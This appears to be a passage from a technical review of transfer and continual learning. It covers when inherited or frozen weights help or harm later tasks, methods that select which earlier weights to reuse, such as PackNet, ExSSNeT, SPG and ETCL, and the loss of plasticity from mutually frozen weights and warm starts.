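The head, the output scales and w combine into a single number c = (v ∘ s)ᵀw, so the network's weights are c·(r ∘ β_s). The output scales therefore add nothing that the head could not already do. The input scales can turn β_s into any target β_t, provided that β_s has no zero entry. Setting c = 1 and r_i = β_t,i / β_s,i gives exactly β_t, which removes the fixed error of sin²θ. For example, if β_s = (0.8, 0.6) and β_t = (0.6, 0.8), the input scales are 0.75 and 1.33.

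In exchange, the later task must now fit d numbers instead of one, as many as a linear network trained from scratch. When γ is above 1, the best-fitting weights are the same as the from-scratch network's, with the same error from label noise. When γ is below 1, the result also depends on the starting point. Suppose that all entries of β_s have the same size, and that training starts at r = 1, changes only r and uses very small steps. The network then keeps the source weights in every direction that the examples do not cover, and without noise its error is (1 − γ)(2 − 2cos θ), the same as for fine-tuning. At 60° and γ = 0.1, this error is 0.90, compared with 0.75 for a head alone. The later task no longer gets the data saving from fitting a single number, but it still benefits from a good start when the tasks are less than 60° apart.

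If the entries of β_s differ in size, the network learns to use some inputs more slowly than others in the later task. The gradient for r_i is proportional to β_s,i, and the effect of a change in r_i on the network is also proportional to β_s,i. The network therefore learns to use an input with half the source weight a quarter as fast, and it never learns to use one with zero source weight, which is how the frozen wrong-colour filter blocked the coloured-bar task.

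Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study a network in which each effective weight is a product of two trainable numbers, one from each layer. Separate positive and negative pathways let the effective weights take either sign. After training on the first task, they reset the output layer's numbers to a fixed size, keep the hidden layer's, and train both layers on new data. They prove that, among all solutions that fit the new data, training finds the one with the lowest total penalty. Using an input generally adds a smaller penalty if the first task gave it a large weight, so inheritance favors reusing old features but still lets the network learn new ones.

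The strength of this preference depends on the initial weights of the first task. The theory predicts that smaller initial weights in the earlier layer let a network reuse its features and refine them, which helps when the later task needs only some of the old features. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings also affected accuracy in residual networks on photographs and in transformers on modular arithmetic. But the hidden weights in these networks keep training, so the results apply to BatchEnsemble only by analogy.

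### Transferred features against random ones

Tahir and colleagues' formulas can be used to compare inheritance with training from scratch, but they include no random-weight control. Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022), in *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, compare inheritance with both training from scratch and random weights. Each input in their data model mixes a small set of hidden features, and a rule applied to the mixing proportions assigns one of two labels. They can replace some of the features, distort them, change the labelling rule, or add and remove features, each by a chosen amount. They train a two-layer ReLU network on the source task, then freeze its first layer and train a new head on the target task.

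Gerace and colleagues first compared inherited features with random features and with training from scratch on real images of handwritten letters. In the source task, the network separated A, B, E and L from C, H, J and S. In the target task, F replaced E and I replaced J. The inherited features performed better than random ones at every number of target examples. They also performed better than a network trained from scratch when there were few examples, by up to 15% on the test set, but worse when there were many. The researchers found the same pattern on synthetic data when they replaced 30% of the hidden features.

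They then varied the similarity of the two labelling rules and the amount of target data, and reached the same conclusions for the other kinds of change.

| Comparison | Where inherited frozen features win | Where they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Against training from scratch | little target data, or closely related tasks | much target data and weakly related tasks |
| Against random frozen features | nearly everywhere | a corner with unrelated tasks |
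| Against fine-tuning them | little target data, where fine-tuning overfits | much target data and weakly related tasks |

In this model, a frozen matrix trained on an unrelated first task can do worse than random weights, but only in a small range of settings. It does worse than a network trained from scratch much more often. The range where random weights do better could be larger when the first task has few examples, since Gerace and colleagues also found that transfer works only if the source task has enough of them.

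Transfer also depended on which task came first. With few target examples, features learned on the full set of letters improved performance on a subset of them by about 10%, while features learned on the subset improved performance on the full set by only about 5%. The gains were similar on the synthetic data when one task had 400 hidden features and the other 100. The tasks shared the same number of features in both directions, but a network that learned the simpler task first lacked features that the harder task needed. This agrees with the finding that first tasks with more classes transfer better.

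Double descent also distorts this comparison, but in the opposite direction from anomalous positive transfer. The networks with frozen features have an error peak at around one example per hidden unit, while the from-scratch network has no peak, so inheritance looks worse near that point than it should. Gerace and colleagues note that tuned regularization or early stopping would probably shrink or remove the peak.

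Their theory analytically predicts the head's error from a given first layer, but they had to train that first layer numerically because no theory describes how a two-layer network learns features in this setting. They also obtained the from-scratch and fine-tuned results by simulation.

### Harm from weak shared signals

Inheritance can also do harm for reasons other than missing features. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, analyse a two-layer convolutional ReLU network whose inputs have one patch of signal and one patch of noise. Part of the signal is common to both tasks, and the rest is specific to each. The later network starts with a fraction of the first network's filters and random values for the rest, and all its filters are then trained.

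Copying weights from the first network provably helps more when a larger fraction is copied, the first task has more examples and its data has less noise, as long as the common signal is strong. If the common signal is very weak, copying can harm the later task even when the first network is well trained. Training on the first task makes the copied weights large, and on the new task they amplify noise instead of signal. A larger or cleaner first dataset doesn't prevent this. These results assume many more input dimensions than examples, so they apply where Tahir and colleagues also found that a poor start harms fine-tuning.

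### Two tasks that share one set of weights

Models of continual learning usually also include the error on the first task. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023) studies two linear regression tasks with the same correct weights but different inputs. The learner fits the first task, then fits the second with a penalty of strength μ on the squared distance from its earlier weights, so a very large μ effectively freezes them. The paper splits the total error into forgetting (the rise in first-task error) and intransigence (mainly the failure to learn the second task). Raising μ lowers forgetting and raises intransigence.

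A tuned μ keeps both small for moderately different tasks, but in one of their examples no value works. With 100 examples per task and noise of variance 1, it looks like this:

| | Variance of input 1 | Variance of input 2 | Error variance of the fitted weight 1 | Error variance of the fitted weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Second task | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

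The learner should keep weight 1 from the first task and replace weight 2, about which the first task gave little information. A single penalty can't do this because it restricts changes to both weights equally. Li and colleagues suspect that a penalty based on how much each weight mattered to the first task would solve the problem. The example also shows how a frozen matrix can contain values that are mostly noise. Accuracy on the first task doesn't reveal this noise because the task never required an accurate value for weight 2.

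He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, compare freezing with continued training. In their linear model, each task has p shared weights u and a smaller number of task-specific weights q. Frozen training keeps u from the first task and trains only q on the second. "Initialized training" trains all the weights, starting from their values after the first task, so both methods inherit u. Frozen training forgets less when ‖q₁‖², the squared length of the first task's specific weights, is larger than a weighted sum that includes the squared lengths of both tasks' shared weights, the distances between the two tasks' weights, and the label noise. A similar condition determines when frozen training has the lower average error over both tasks.

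He and colleagues conclude that freezing wins when the tasks are close together. Their condition is stricter than that. The coefficient on the second task's shared weights is

p₂(p + p₂) / (p(p₂ − n₂ − 1)),

where p₂ is the number of task-specific weights and n₂ the number of examples in the second task. This is always above 1. With 900 shared weights, 100 specific ones and 49 examples, it is 2.2, and the first task's shared weights add another 0.1. Even if the two tasks are identical and free of noise, freezing reduces forgetting only if the 100 specific weights have more than 2.3 times the squared length of the 900 shared ones. This is hard to square with the idea that freezing works because most knowledge is shared. The condition is this strict because the first task has too few examples to determine all the weights. The frozen u is therefore incomplete, and q has to compensate.

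He and colleagues also ran both methods on residual networks. The table shows the average accuracy on new tasks, measured just after training on each, and the average accuracy lost on old tasks by the end of the sequence.

| Benchmark | New tasks, continued training | New tasks, frozen | Forgetting, continued training | Forgetting, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 91.83% | 90.44% | 23.30 | 21.10 |
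| Split CIFAR-100 | 60.72% | 57.37% | 24.84 | 23.96 |
| Split CUB-200 (birds) | 57.32% | 56.27% | 21.28 | 21.18 |
| Permuted MNIST | 97.82% | 97.53% | 30.76 | 29.21 |

Freezing the shared weights made every new task slightly harder to learn, by 0.3 to 3.4 points, and reduced forgetting by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Forgetting stayed high because the task-specific weights kept changing from task to task. BatchEnsemble and supermasks don't have that problem, so for them only the drop in performance on new tasks matters. That drop may be larger for BatchEnsemble because it has few fast weights.

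### What separates the models from real networks

The linear model conflicts most clearly with the experiments on random weights. In a linear network whose layers are as wide as its input, a random W loses no information, because a head can undo it. With more examples than input dimensions, a head on a frozen random W therefore matches a from-scratch network, while a head on the inherited W keeps an error of sin²θ. On Split-CIFAR100, however, heads did much better on the inherited W than on a random one. Image classification needs non-linear features, which a linear head cannot build from whatever a random network computes. The linear model captures the information that a first task discards but not the non-linear features that the task builds. Gerace and colleagues' ReLU model captures both, and in it random features rarely perform best.

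The single surviving direction also results from the set-up. Tahir and colleagues' network has one output, starts from almost zero weights and trains until it fits the source task completely. A source task with many outputs could leave as many directions as it has outputs, and the fixed error would then be only the part of the target outside those directions. Networks that start from ordinary random weights also keep some features they do not need, as Hermann and Lampinen's colour-trained networks kept some shape features.

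Anguita and colleagues point out another limit of linear networks with a single output and full matrices. These networks are biased toward the same solutions in the rich and lazy regimes, so they cannot show the benefit that real networks gain from learning to use only a few relevant features.

It is also unclear how to calculate γ for images. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a task with 2,500 training images would have γ = 0.8, and inheritance could easily help. But pixels are correlated, and Gerace and colleagues cite estimates that images in CIFAR-10, a similar dataset, vary in about 35 independent directions. Using that number makes γ about 70, where the linear model predicts that a frozen matrix harms a later task unless the tasks match almost exactly. The formulas therefore can't predict the result on a particular benchmark, though they predict that a frozen matrix becomes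 less useful as the later task's own data grows.

Most of the models also change only one thing between tasks. Tahir and colleagues keep the inputs the same and change the correct weights, while Li and colleagues do the reverse. In a sequence such as photographs followed by sketches, both change. All of these models stop after two tasks, so they don't predict how well a matrix fitted to the first task would work for the twentieth.

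## Choosing which earlier weights to reuse

The solvable models predict that inherited features can harm a later task. Researchers can test this directly in real networks by training on the same later task twice, once with a set of earlier weights available and once with those weights switched off. If performance is better without the earlier weights, they were harming the task. This test requires a network with some free weights left, because a task that only rescales a frozen W has no working network once W is switched off.

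When a task has free weights, the network can in principle ignore a useless old feature by giving it a weight of zero. Sharing old features therefore doesn't reduce what the network can compute, so any drop in performance must come from training.

### Sharing everything, or leaving out whole tasks

*PackNet* (2017) trains a network on the first task, prunes it by setting some of its weights to zero, retrains the remaining weights to recover accuracy, and freezes them. The next task trains the pruned weights, and the cycle repeats. Each new task uses all the frozen weights as well as its own.

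Andle, Payani and Yasaei Sekeh (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Weight Sharing Decisions on Knowledge Transfer*, assigned whole filters to each task so that they could switch an earlier task's filters on or off. After each task they pruned 65% of the unfrozen filters in each layer, which left the second task 65% of the filters to train and the sixth about 12%. Switched-off filters stay frozen, so switching them off gives the new task no extra filters to train.

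The experiments used three sequences of six tasks. The first alternates shuffled handwritten digits with ten-class pieces of CIFAR-100. The second keeps those pieces but replaces the digits with Japanese characters, Latin letters and digits, and clothing. The third starts with Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 100,000 images), continues with CIFAR-10, and ends with four CIFAR-100 pieces. The table gives a ResNet-18's mean accuracy over the six tasks.

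| Earlier filters that each new task uses | Shuffled digits and photographs | Characters, clothing and photographs | Tiny ImageNet first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.84% | 72.70% | 69.29% |
| None | 79.14% | 75.88% | 55.68% |
| Only the task with the lowest score | 71.35% | 72.68% | 68.97% |
| All except the task with the lowest score | 78.18% | 74.96% | 61.69% |
| Chosen by hand | 79.79% | 76.45% | 69.45% |

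The second task gives the clearest test because it has only one earlier task to inherit from. When the first task was shuffled digits, a second task of ten photograph classes scored 47.7% with the digit filters and 65.0% without them. When the first task was Japanese characters, the scores were 53.2% and 63.1%. After Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 scored about the same either way, but the next task, a piece of CIFAR-100, scored 78.3% with only the Tiny ImageNet filters and 59.1% with no inherited filters. CIFAR-10 had 50,000 training images and the CIFAR-100 piece had 5,000, which fits the prediction that inheritance matters less as a task's own data grows, but the CIFAR-100 piece also had fewer free filters.

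Reusing weights from an earlier task can hurt a later one even when the earlier task looks suitable. In one experiment, a VGG-16 network learned CIFAR-10, then one part of CIFAR-100, then another part. Accuracy on the last task was 75.0% with only the CIFAR-10 filters, 62.5% with only the filters from the first CIFAR-100 part, and 64.2% with both. With both sets available, the network could have ignored the weaker filters, but training did not find that solution.

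The scores in the table measure how strongly the responses of an earlier task's filters in one layer correlate with those in the next when the network processes the new task's images. In experiments with two tasks, Andle and colleagues found that the filters with low scores were the more useful ones, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that these filters may be less specialised to their original task.

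Over six tasks, choosing by this score worked poorly. A filter may take input from older filters that its own task reused, so reusing it means reusing those as well. The most recent task often had the lowest score, and reusing its filters usually meant reusing all the earlier ones, which is why the "all" and "lowest score" rows nearly match. In the third sequence, Tiny ImageNet routinely had the lowest score, so the rule that excluded the lowest-scoring task excluded the most useful filters.

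The hand-picked selections shared digits with digits and photographs with photographs, or shared only the Tiny ImageNet weights. With ResNet-18, this beat the better of "all" and "none" by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. With VGG-16, it did worse than "none" on two sequences and worse than "all" on the third. Whether to share at all mattered far more than which weights to share. Andle and colleagues also replaced the residual connections in ResNet-18 with convolutions and removed the learned scales and shifts from normalization, so an ordinary network might suffer less from unsuitable filters.

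### Choosing individual weights

*Helpful or Harmful* (Jin and Kim, 2022) extends PackNet by selecting which earlier weights each new task reuses. The method gives each earlier task a trainable score and adjusts the scores by gradient descent while it trains the new weights. This avoids trying every combination of earlier tasks, which would take 2^(t−1) training runs for task t, or 524,288 for the twentieth. The new task uses weights only from earlier tasks whose scores pass a threshold. Among those weights, the method keeps the ones to which the new task's predictions are most sensitive, as measured by the squared gradient.

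They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then on five other datasets, pruning as much after each task as PackNet did. They also compared their results with those of Piggyback, a method by Mallya and colleagues that learns masks over the frozen ImageNet weights.

| Task, in order | PackNet | Piggyback | Jin and Kim | Weights used by PackNet | Weights used by Jin and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
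| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 75.7% | 12.5 million | 12.5 million |
| Bird species | 80.4% | 81.5% | 84.1% | 15.6 million | 14.5 million |
| Car models | 86.1% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 18.0 million | 15.9 million |
| Flowers | 93.0% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 19.7 million | 15.2 million |
| Paintings | 69.4% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 21.0 million | 9.4 million |
| Sketches | 76.7% | 79.9% | 76.2% | 22.0 million | 4.1 million |

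Selection raised accuracy by 1.9 to 5.7 points on four of the five later tasks. On sketches, accuracy fell by half a point, but selection used less than a fifth of the weights. Piggyback trains no new weights except a head, yet it beat PackNet on all five tasks. Dropping inherited weights seems to have helped more than training new ones, although starting from an unpruned ImageNet network may also have helped Piggyback.

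To test whether smaller networks simply do better, Jin and Kim also picked old weights at random, in the same proportion as their method. On five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, random selection averaged 96.3%, sharing everything 96.8%, and their method 97.3%. So it mattered which weights were reused, not just how many. Their method beat sharing everything by only half a point, probably because the tasks are so alike that few old weights do harm.

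### Masks over weights that each task trains

In Wortsman and colleagues' method, each task has a mask that selects its weights from a random matrix that is never trained. Yadav and Bansal (2022) added weight training to this method in *Exclusive Supermask Subnetwork Training for Continual Learning* and called the result ExSSNeT. For each new task, ExSSNeT first learns a mask that keeps, by default, a tenth of the weights. It then trains only the selected weights that no earlier mask selected. The new task can use weights trained on earlier tasks but can't change them, so performance on earlier tasks doesn't drop.

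| Method | Five CIFAR-100 tasks | Five TinyImageNet tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Masks on random weights | 62.1% | 50.6% |
| The same, starting from a chosen earlier mask | 67.1% | 53.3% |
| ExSSNeT | 67.3% | 52.0% |
| ExSSNeT, starting from a chosen earlier mask | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Separate networks | 75.5% | 53.7% |

Training the weights added 5.2 points on CIFAR-100, 1.4 on TinyImageNet, and 6.7 on ten ImageNet tasks of 100 classes each. Little of this gain seems to come from inheritance. On CIFAR-100, earlier tasks had already trained 17.3% of the weights in the average ExSSNeT mask. That share would be about 18% for five masks that each keep a random tenth of the weights, so the search picked trained weights about as often as chance would. The gain more likely comes from training each task's own weights.

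To choose a starting mask, Yadav and Bansal pass a small sample of the new task's data through each earlier task's subnetwork, the part of the network that its mask keeps. They split the resulting features in two and classify each example in one half by its nearest neighbours in the other. The earlier task with the highest accuracy supplies the starting mask, provided that its accuracy is better than chance. Unlike the average of all earlier masks that Wortsman and colleagues used, this method can leave out unhelpful tasks.

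Choosing a starting mask for each new task improved ExSSNeT by 3.2 points on CIFAR-100, and earlier tasks had trained 48.8% of the weights in the average resulting mask. But the same step added 5.0 points when the weights were purely random, so knowing which connections to keep probably helped more than inheriting their trained values.

### Unsuitable features or too few free weights

Methods that freeze part of the network for each task can hinder later tasks in two ways. The inherited features may be unsuitable, or the network may have too few free weights left to learn better ones. Andle and colleagues found both problems. In the sequence of digits and photographs, reusing the digit filters lowered accuracy on the second task by 17 points, even though 65% of the filters were still trainable. When tasks shared nothing, accuracy on the three sets of photographs fell from 65.0% to 61.7% and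 then to 58.9%, as the share of trainable filters fell from 65% to 27% and then to 12%. The sets contain different classes, but VGG-16 showed the same decline.

HAT, the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task* (2018), is known to run short of free weights. It multiplies each unit's output by a number close to 0 or 1. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) gives this number as σ(s·e), where e is learned on the current task, s is a large constant and σ maps any value into the range from 0 to 1. If s is 400, an e of 0.01 gives 0.98 and an e of −0.01 gives 0.02. Units with values near 1 belong to the task, and training on later tasks cannot change the weights that feed them. In a layer with 512 inputs, protecting one unit therefore freezes 512 weights.

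Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues (2023) proposed protecting weights partially instead, in *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning*. Their method, SPG, scores each weight from 0 to 1 for its importance to earlier tasks, using the size of its gradient after training, and multiplies the weight's later updates by one minus that score. A weight with a score of 0.9 still learns, at a tenth of the usual rate. Each task uses the whole network, without masks. The table shows the share of weights that each method had blocked completely by the end, and its forward transfer relative to separate networks, in percentage points.

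| Sequence | Blocked by HAT | HAT's forward transfer | Blocked by SPG | SPG's forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks from CIFAR-100 | 41.8% | −4.0 | 2.0% | +5.5 |
| 20 tasks from CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | −4.6 | 5.2% | +5.0 |
| 10 tasks from TinyImageNet | 57.5% | +2.0 | 0.9% | +8.9 |
| 100 tasks from ImageNet | 99.9% | −3.8 | 6.3% | +10.2 |
| Handwriting of 10 people | 97.9% | +2.9 | 1.1% | +5.9 |

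Konishi and colleagues blame HAT's losses mainly on running out of capacity. Its forward transfer tended to fall as more tasks arrived, at least when the tasks had different classes. But the handwriting tasks benefited from inherited weights even though HAT had blocked nearly all of them, presumably because features learned from one writer are useful for the next. Running out of free weights does the most damage when the old features also don't suit the new task.

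SPG's flexibility allows some forgetting, an average of 4.0 points on the five sequences with different classes, but its final accuracy there was still 61.8%, against 55.4% for HAT. When Konishi and colleagues turned SPG's scores into all-or-nothing protection, accuracy fell to 57.7%. Since SPG shares every old feature, these results suggest that unselective sharing does less harm when the features can still adjust. *SPARS* (2026) also relaxes the strict separation by isolating tasks overall and penalizing changes to the most important weights.

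When no free weights remain, ExSSNeT can still learn a mask over the existing ones for a new task, whereas PackNet can only add a new head. After 100 tasks on TinyImageNet, 90% of the weights in ExSSNeT's average mask already belonged to earlier tasks, but its accuracy was 91.21%, compared with 90.34% for masks on random weights.

### Judging an earlier task before training

Choosing well requires an estimate of which earlier tasks will help. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, begin with a bound on the error. For an earlier task i, a new task t and a single predictor h, they prove that

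error of h on t ≤ error of h on i + d + L,

where d measures how far the two tasks' inputs differ and L how much their correct labels differ on the same inputs. They conclude that negative transfer disappears exactly when d and L are both zero. The bound does not support that. It sets only an upper limit on the error, and it does not involve the from-scratch network that defines negative transfer. It also ignores the new head, which in the linear model of Tahir and colleagues made up for a reversal of every label, the case where L is largest.

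ETCL learns a mask for each task and trains only the weights that no earlier task uses. Before training, it passes 5% of the new task's data through both the current network and an untrained copy. In each network, it extracts the main directions of the features and computes their distance from those it stored for every earlier task. If an earlier task is much closer in the trained network than in the untrained one, ETCL counts the two tasks as similar. Once, at the start of training, it adds the gradient computed through the most similar task's mask to the new task's gradient, to steer the search toward weights that helped before.

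The published formula for this test divides each distance by the sum of the distances to all earlier tasks, so the scaled distances always add up to 1. For the second task, the only scaled distance is 1 in both networks, so the test can never find the first task similar. The thresholds, between 0.50 and 0.95, require such a large drop that at most one earlier task could qualify. The code probably computes something different. Wang and colleagues also set the threshold separately for each dataset, which a learner that meets tasks one at a time could not do.

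ETCL's results are nevertheless good. On four sequences of similar tasks, such as recognising different people's handwriting, forward transfer (the gain over separate networks) averaged +10.6 points for ETCL and +2.8 for WSN, a related mask method without a similarity test. On two sequences that mixed similar and dissimilar tasks, ETCL averaged +1.4 and WSN −2.9. On five sequences of dissimilar tasks, ETCL's final accuracy was higher than that of separate networks on three, but 2.2 points lower on the sequence of ten CIFAR-100 tasks.

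Removing the gradient step lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.0 points on the similar and mixed sequences. Replacing the distance measure with Euclidean distance lowered it by 1.7 to 9.9 points, so how ETCL measured similarity affected accuracy more than how it used that measurement.

Similarity is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. The distance between two tasks is the same in both directions, but Rosenfeld and Tsotsos found that drawings prepared a network for photographs better than photographs did for drawings. Andle and colleagues found that two pieces of the same dataset were a worse match than CIFAR-10 and one of those pieces. Yadav and Bansal's nearest-neighbour test avoids part of this problem by measuring how well the old features classify the new data, but it ignores what the new task's own weights could add. Meng and colleagues measured the transfer between pairs of tasks and used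 the results to check their predictions and avoid harmful sources. A sequence of 20 tasks has 190 such pairs.

Some tests for choosing which weights to reuse add little training time. The nearest-neighbour test works with 640 examples and raised the time for a full ExSSNeT run on CIFAR-100 from 168 to 173 minutes. ETCL averaged 4.7 seconds per pass through the data, against 4.3 for WSN, and used 2.2 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6. But the training time of CAT, an older method that uses a separate model to detect similar tasks, grows with the square of the number of tasks, and Konishi and colleagues could not finish its run on 100 tasks.

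The harm from a wrong choice depends on how the method uses it. ExSSNeT uses the chosen mask only as a starting point, so further training can correct a bad choice. CAT lets a new task change the weights of earlier tasks classified as similar, so a wrong classification can cause serious forgetting.

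## When the inherited weights keep training

Training on a later task can also start from the first task's weights and keep updating them. The network can then replace any feature that does not suit the new task. In the linear model of Tahir and colleagues, enough later data erases the effect of the starting point, but in Rosenfeld and Tsotsos's coloured-bar test the effect of a bad start sometimes remained. In experiments with larger networks, some effects of an earlier task persist through much more training, while the benefit of a good start can fade within a few tasks.

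### Weights that keep each other at zero

*On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning* (Zilly, Achille and colleagues, 2021) describes one way an earlier task can reduce a network's plasticity, its remaining ability to learn new tasks. Suppose a signal passes through a weight a in one layer, a normalization scale b, and a weight c in the next layer, so that the three affect the output only through their product, a × b × c. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the product of the other two. If all three are zero, their gradients are zero too, and training leaves them at zero however useful the signal would be to a new task. The paper calls such weights mutually frozen.

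Weight decay can drive weights into this state by shrinking them slightly at each training step. Suppose all three weights equal x, the new task pushes their product upward with strength e, and the decay has strength λ. The push on each weight is then ex² and the decay is λx, so weights smaller than λ/e shrink. With e = 1 and λ = 0.001, this threshold is 0.001, so three weights of 0.01 grow and three weights of 0.0005 shrink towards zero. With only two weights in the product, the push is ex, so a pair can grow from any size above zero if e is greater than λ. Zilly and colleagues show more generally that groups of three are stable at zero and that pairs can escape under certain conditions.

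When Zilly and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, frozen groups appeared in the first layers soon after training began, and their number kept growing. This happened only with fairly strong weight decay. To separate the effect of frozen groups from that of zeros in general, they started a convolutional network with about 98% of its weights at or near zero. The network still reached 92.1% on CIFAR-10 when every zero weight had at least one nonzero partner. Accuracy fell to 67.0% when zeros were grouped in pairs and to 14.0% when they were grouped in threes, where guessing gives 10%. Because the researchers placed these zeros by hand, the test shows that frozen groups block learning but not that an earlier task creates enough of them to matter.

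### Ignoring variation that does not matter

Zilly and colleagues explain why weight decay can lock weights even though it usually improves accuracy. They compare how the output responds to a weight with how it responds to the input. In a network that computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), the effect of a first-layer weight on the output depends on how f₃ responds to f₂, how f₂ responds to f₁, and how f₁ responds to the weight. The effect of a change in the input depends on the same responses of f₃ and f₂, and on how f₁ responds to the input. If the shared responses cancel changes to f₁ in some direction, the network cannot learn through those changes, and it ignores input changes that produce them. Zilly and colleagues prove that, as long as the factors that are not shared are non-zero, a loss of plasticity always comes with some change to the input that the network ignores.

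For example, suppose the first task is to name animals in photographs taken in all kinds of light. Weights that measure brightness do not help, so they decay to zero. A second animal task benefits, because the network already ignores lighting and needs fewer examples to learn the new animals. But a later task that asks whether a photograph shows day or night needs the brightness weights, and they may now be frozen.

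Zilly and colleagues tested the harm from the inherited weights by applying a reset before the later task. The reset added a small multiple of an identity filter, which copies its input, to every filter and raised the normalization scales, so that no group of weights stayed at zero. The table shows accuracy on the later task.

| First training, then later task | Network | Weights frozen in threes | Without reset | With reset |
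|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred CIFAR-10, then sharp | ResNet-18 | 300,000 | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Blurred CIFAR-10, then sharp | AlexNet | 0 | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| House numbers, then CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 3.5 million | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 73.1% | 74.2% |
| ImageNet, then CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 70,000 | 84.2% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet, then tissue images | ResNet-50 | 70,000 | 87.8% | 89.3% |

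AlexNet has no normalization scales and no frozen weights, and the reset did not help it. Elsewhere the gains are small, and some are no larger than the spread across the three runs behind each result. The comparison also lacks a network trained from scratch, so it shows how much the frozen weights hurt performance but not whether starting from inherited weights helped or hurt overall.

The number of frozen weights seems to depend on the first task. In a ResNet-18, training on sharp images left 80,000 weights frozen in threes. Training on blurred images left about four times as many, and training on house numbers left far more. A poor or narrow first task may therefore freeze more of the network. But the count did not predict the benefit of resetting. The house-number network gained 1.3 points from resetting, and so did a network that moved from CIFAR-10 to pictures of clothing with only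 90,000 weights frozen in threes.

Zilly and colleagues also found evidence that the inherited limits can help. Resetting helped only when the later task had enough examples, and they suspect that with few examples the network needs the inherited limits. Among networks that had finished the later task, those with some frozen weights did best and those with many did worst. The best results came from weak weight decay or a low learning rate on the blurred images, followed by higher values on the sharp ones. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) also focuses on pretrained weights close to zero, because they are less likely to affect the output much.

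If W is frozen after the first task, it cannot be reset, and under BatchEnsemble a channel that decayed to zero during that task stays off for every later task.

### Warm starts

Warm starting means training a network on part of the data before training it on the full dataset. Ash and Adams found in 2020 that warm-started networks learn faster but generalize worse than networks trained from random weights, according to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026). *FIRE* (2026), a method for partly resetting networks, lists suspected causes, including weak gradients, features that hardly change, and first datasets that are small or have wrong labels. Small datasets and wrong labels are properties of the earlier task, but weak gradients could come from long training on any data.

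Experiments that keep the length of the first training fixed and change only its data can separate the effects of length and data. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 first on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and then for 160 passes on the clean images. At the same moderate level of corruption, changes to brightness or colour saturation did no measurable harm. Blur, fog and snow reduced accuracy by less than 2 points, while pixelation, JPEG compression and random noise reduced it more. The harm therefore depends on what the first images contain. Longer first training on only 1,000 of the 50,000 clean images did even more harm than heavy corruption.

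Much of this damage was reversible. Pawlak's learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% after every pass, so after 140 passes it was about 0.0014, too low for newly arrived clean images to change the weights much. Returning the rate to 0.1 when the clean images arrived removed the damage from a small first dataset and nearly all the damage from pixelated images. Restarting at a lower rate worked less well. A comparison that lets the learning rate keep falling across tasks can make inherited weights look more harmful than they are.

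Pawlak's two phases share the same ten classes, which makes recovery easier than it would be with a new task. The remedy also worked less well when only some classes had corrupted images at first. The final network then often mistook images of other classes for the initially corrupted ones, an error that overall accuracy can hide.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why larger steps help. It uses the term primacy bias for cases where a network trained on one task does worse on a new one than a randomly initialized network would. In networks with normalization layers, doubling the weights can leave the output unchanged but reduces the effect of each update. For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the squared length of the weights, so doubling the weights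 cuts it to a quarter. Weights that grew during the first task therefore make the network slow to replace its old features.

Their remedy returns the weights to their original length after each update and raises the learning rate from time to time. It improved accuracy after warm starts in image classification and helped in reinforcement learning. Each increase has to be temporary because the network needs a low learning rate to reach its best accuracy.

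Resets do not always work as well as larger steps did for Pawlak. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) trained networks for 100 passes on half of the data and then for 100 on all of it. Partly resetting the weights of a VGG-16 sometimes led to higher accuracy than training without a warm start, but in smaller networks the gains were marginal. The distance between the old and new data also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* finds that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually, and most earlier experiments changed them abruptly.

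### Directions of change that outlast a task

An earlier task may also affect how features change later. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied four networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, the small transformer DeiT-Tiny, the compact convolutional network MobileNetV3-Small, and MLP-Mixer, built from fully connected layers. Each learned either five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10 or four ten-class tasks from CIFAR-100, while replaying stored old examples.

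To find the early directions, Deng and colleagues tracked a network's features for 500 fixed images from the first task. The features for one image are a list of 192 to 1,024 numbers, depending on the network's design. The researchers measured how these lists changed while the network learned the second task, subtracted the change that all the images shared, and extracted the directions in which the lists still changed most. They repeated this over six training runs and kept the 8 to 24 directions that the runs had most in common, which they call a scaffold.

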